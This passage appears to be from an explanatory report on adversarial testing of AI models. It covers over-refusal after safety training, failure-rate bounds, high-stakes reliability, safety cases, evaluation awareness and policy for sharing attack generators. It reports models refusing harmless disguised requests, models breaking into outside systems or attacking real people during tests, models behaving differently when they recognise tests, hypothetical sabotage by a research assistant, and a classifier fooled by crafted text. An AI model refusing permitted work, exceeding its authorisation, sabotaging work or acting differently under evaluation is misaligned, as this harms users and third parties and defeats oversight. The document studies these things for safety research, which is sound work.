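| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
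| Ordinary harmless requests (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest prompts mostly taught the model to refuse anything that looked like an attack, so the training looked very successful when judged only by the attacks. The control shows that extra training alone explains about ten points of the increase in refusals of disguised requests, and the attack prompts explain the other 51.

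Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data undid much of the damage but made the model easier to attack. On another set of attacks, 4.4% succeeded against the version trained on random attacks and harmless requests, compared with 3.2% against the original model. A smaller Llama model showed the same trade-off, and its refusals of disguised harmless requests rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training on the hardest attacks alone. Gupta and colleagues tested only these two related models, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

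Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A harmful request also contains harmless language. For example, a request for help making a fake customer testimonial might include "can you help me" and "create a video", and training can link those phrases to refusal along with the dishonest part.

To test this, the researchers removed the harmful part from each training request. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with weakened safeguards refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests, it refused all of them. When the researchers gave most of the weight in training to general harmless instructions, it still refused 71%. Rewording the harmless requests to make them less similar to the training requests lowered this to 45%, as we would expect if the refusals depended on that similarity.

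The same method can produce better training data. When the researchers trained a model on the harmful requests combined with about 22,000 general instructions, it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests adapted from the harmful ones, it refused 1%. In one test, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time before training, 8.0% after training with the adapted requests, and 1.4% after training with the general instructions. The model trained with the adapted requests still refused 59% of the requests in a difficult test of needless refusals, up from 17% before training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these rates are approximate.

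A common test for needless refusals is XSTest, which *MAGIC* (2026), a paper about training attackers and defenders together, uses. It has 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 harmful ones that it should refuse, so a model can't score well by refusing or accepting everything. But the harmless prompts in XSTest are plain requests, and Gupta and colleagues' model refused disguised requests far more often than plain ones. Developers should therefore also test harmless requests that resemble the generator's attacks. They can make these by removing the harmful part from attacks kept out of the training data, then having people confirm that what remains is harmless.

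## False reassurance and misuse

Even if the generator writes 3,000 new queries and the target answers every one correctly, the target may still have failures that nobody has found.

### What a clean result proves

By the earlier 3/ε rule, 3,000 queries would have a 95% chance of exposing a failure rate of 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the target fails fewer than one in 1,000 of this generator's queries.

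That bound assumes that the queries are independent and that the judge catches every error. If the 3,000 queries are 50 questions, each worded 60 ways, and the wording never changes the outcome, the developer has run only 50 independent tests and the bound is about 6%. If the judge misses half of all wrong responses, the original bound doubles to 0.2%.

The bound applies to ordinary use only if the generator also writes ordinary queries. If w is the largest importance weight p(x)/g(x) of any query, then

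$$E_p[L] \;\le\; w\,E_g[L].$$

For the half-and-half mixture of ordinary and generated queries, w is at most 2, so 3,000 clean results put the ordinary error rate below 0.2%. But the 1,500 ordinary queries alone would give the same bound. If the test uses only generated queries and the generator never writes kind A, w is infinite and there is no bound, however often the target fails on kind A.

A generator may also find no failures because it is bad at finding them. Developers can check this by training copies of the target to fail on particular kinds of query, then training the generator against each copy. If it finds only three of ten planted faults, finding none in the real target is weak evidence that the target has none. Even a generator that finds all ten could miss natural faults, because those may be harder to find.

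Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that was too narrow. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

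### When one failure is too many

How much a missed failure matters depends on how much harm it can do before the model is retrained. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If a recipe assistant starts recommending too much salt, users complain, developers retrain it and little harm is done. In a high-stakes situation, a single bad decision can do serious damage before anyone has time to retrain the model.

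Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more than about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a model that always acts as it should, ignoring a constant factor. If a mistake costs at most $1 and k is 100, this allows a loss of $100,000 over a million decisions, or ten cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it allows only one cent per decision. But if one decision can cost $1 billion, the formula allows a loss of $100 trillion over the first million decisions, so it offers no protection.

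Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation can also deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

A generator helps developers find mistakes early in a low-stakes setting, and ordinary use will reveal many of the rest, but when the stakes are high, developers need to find the failures before release. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the danger that a model performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on a later input. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate is far too weak here. Even if it applied to ordinary use, it would allow a product that handles a billion queries a day to fail on a million of them.

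### An attempt at very high reliability

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate failures in a task where mistakes did no real harm. A language model added one sentence to each fan fiction excerpt. The target was a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt, and the researchers treated each such continuation it accepted as a catastrophe.

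They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then attacked it in three ways, retraining it after each:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand that described an injury but got a low injury score from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This gave 12,514 more.
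3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave another 4,904.

Each new batch replaced an equal number of the original examples, so every version of the classifier trained on the same amount of data. The final filter rejected any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Human raters still found the accepted continuations about as good as unfiltered ones.

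| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure but made no measurable difference to ordinary reliability. Each version of the classifier missed only two or three injuries in the ordinary test of 100,033 examples, so even a test that large could not separate the versions. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not fixed.

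The researchers also made an early attempt to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no program that could reliably recognise injuries, so they rewarded the model when two classifiers trained on different data disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had raised a false alarm, not because the other had missed an injury. The attacks also became repetitive.

In a follow-up later that year, Redwood Research, the organisation behind the project, said that it had fallen well short of its goal and that the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the text only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

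Redwood Research suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. It had retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. It had also asked them to push the injury score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases instead of blatant ones. The classifier was probably too small as well. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless, although most contained injuries. Given these weaknesses, Redwood Research did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

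Official testers also measure how long it takes to find a failure. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If a team finds failures at a constant average rate and finds none in 30 hours, we can be 95% confident that it needs more than ten hours per failure on average. But another team may be much faster. Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures than their contractors did, partly because they used different tactics.

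### Safety arguments that allow rare errors

Two recent proposals for making advanced AI safe also limit errors only on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines how a company could argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage its work. In training, two models debate a question, and a model that imitates human judges decides the rewards. If honesty is the best strategy and training has found it, at most a small fraction ε of the assistant's outputs are wrong. Training continues during use to keep that fraction from growing.

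The argument also holds only if a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. The assistant works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and developers reset it after each run. For example, a hypothetical assistant that takes 10,000 actions per run with an ε of 0.1% makes ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million has enough bad actions for sabotage that requires 30, but nearly every run has enough for sabotage that requires only one.

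The average can also hide how errors cluster. If one run in 100 contains 1,000 bad actions and the rest contain none, the average is still ten per run, but sabotage is possible in 1% of runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't hold in high-stakes settings, and that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of it even in low-stakes settings.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. For a statement y in context x, let Q(y|x) be the model's probability and P(y|x) the ideal one, which follows from the training data and the starting assumptions by Bayes' rule. For a chosen level ρ, the model is overconfident if either

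$$Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{and}\ P < 1-\rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{and}\ P > \rho.$$

With ρ = 0.1, for example, the model is overconfident if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal is below 90%. If Q approaches P on the queries the model receives in use, the share of overconfident answers approaches zero as training continues.

Despite this result, the model may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training (Remark 4.15). The paper's separate safety theorem concerns models that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, so it does not cover isolated honest mistakes either.

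Rare mistakes matter more when a system is searching for them. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their model to check actions proposed by an untrusted AI system. If each harmful proposal has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of passing the check, a system that makes 100,000 such proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### What a search could add

A search for high-error queries could test some of the assumptions behind these arguments. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the debating models are not avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train the other against it, as developers train a generator against a fixed target. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, the earlier training probably did not miss a much better strategy for its opponent.

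A search could also show what the rare errors look like. Buhl and colleagues suggest that human judges may be less likely to miss serious errors than minor ones, in which case the errors that survive training would do little harm. Rewarding a generator for finding serious errors that the judges miss would test this.

The main difficulty in training a generator against Bengio and colleagues' model is measuring the model's errors, because nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities exactly. The generator could look for contradictions instead. If the model gives a statement a 97% chance of being true and its negation 20%, the two add up to 117%, so at least one must be off by 8.5 percentage points or more. This method would miss wrong probabilities that are consistent with each other.

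Finding a few failures would not refute either argument, since both allow for some. Developers would have to show that failures are more common in real use than the argument permits, either by testing ordinary queries or by correcting for how the generator chose its queries. If the generator finds no failures, the arguments still limit only the average failure rate and don't guarantee correct behavior on every query. Coverage estimates and methods for estimating rare outputs can reduce the uncertainty, but they rely on their own assumptions. If a target misbehaves only when it sees one particular 12-digit number, and similar numbers have no effect, a generator has almost no chance of finding the trigger.

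The target may also pass because it recognises artificial queries as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Realistic queries therefore give better evidence of how the target will behave in use.

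Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

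### Sharing generators without helping attackers

Attackers can also use a generator trained to find harmful behaviour for developers, and the successful queries it has stored will work as attacks without changes. The target's responses can be even more dangerous than the queries if they contain harmful instructions. But queries that expose arithmetic mistakes are of little use to an attacker.

Lee and colleagues found that attacks often work on models other than the one the generator trained against, so an attacker could train a generator in private and later use it on a company's product. This also helps defenders, because retraining on queries found against one model can protect others, as it did in the *Active Attacks* experiments.

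Another reason to publish is to let others check the results. A reader who sees only a success rate can't tell whether it reflects many real failures, one repeated trick or a judge's false alarms. For example, people found the false alarms in the *Coin Flip for Safety* study only by reading the responses.

The case for restriction is strongest before developers have fixed the failures. An attacker can use a published query the same day, while retraining, testing and replacing a model may take weeks. Developers also can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

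Secrecy may not last, though, because attackers could train their own generator. Padmakumar and colleagues' general-purpose generator took about 720 GPU-hours to train, or about $1,400 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Withholding such a generator mainly delays attackers, which is worthwhile if developers use the time to repair their models. The weights of a general-purpose generator need more protection than those of a single-purpose one, because it accepts new goals in plain language.

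One policy for everything would be too strict for some material and too loose for the rest. The table suggests a starting point.

| Material | Benefit of sharing it | Main risk | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and overall results | Others can repeat the work | Usually small | Publish |
| Queries that expose ordinary mistakes | Better tests and training data | Future models may train on the test | Publish most and keep some private |
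| Queries that draw out harmful content | Other developers can fix the same failures | Ready-made attacks | Send to affected developers first, then to vetted researchers |
| Trained attack generators | Others can test new models | New attacks on demand | Give vetted users controlled access |
| Harmful responses | Others can check the judge | Dangerous information | Limit access to reviewers who need it |

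Researchers have released much of the lower-risk material. Ziegler and colleagues published their adversarial examples and model weights, which are useful only for fooling a filter for fan fiction. *EvalDetectBench*, which has two co-authors at UK AISI, provides its software and data openly. UK AISI announced in June 2026 that it was also releasing parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

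Organisations often send findings about a company's model to the people who can act on them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI uses results from its GPT-Red attacker to train its new models. After the security incidents, Anthropic notified everyone affected and published its findings. Anthropic's experience with METR also supports sharing sensitive records with outside evaluators.

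### Protecting human reviewers

Checking a generator's results can expose people to a great deal of harmful text. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, 2.4% of ordinary examples contained an injury, compared with 84% of the examples in the final adversarial test. Adversarial examples also need more reviewers. The first two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary examples, and a third person had to read the text whenever they disagreed.

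More than 100 people labelled text for the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The researchers answered "N/A" to the question about risks to participants on the paper's checklist. They also couldn't say how much the labellers earned per hour, because an outside company handled the contracts. People who check a generator for threats, abuse or instructions for violence may have to read much worse material than the fiction these labellers read.

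Developers should tell reviewers what kind of material to expect, let them refuse particular topics without losing pay, limit how long they spend reviewing and offer support afterwards. Software can hide the target's response until a reviewer needs it, or show only the relevant passage. Developers can also avoid asking for more precision than a decision requires. Checking 400 failures instead of 100 only halves the margin of error, but gives people four times as much harmful text to read.
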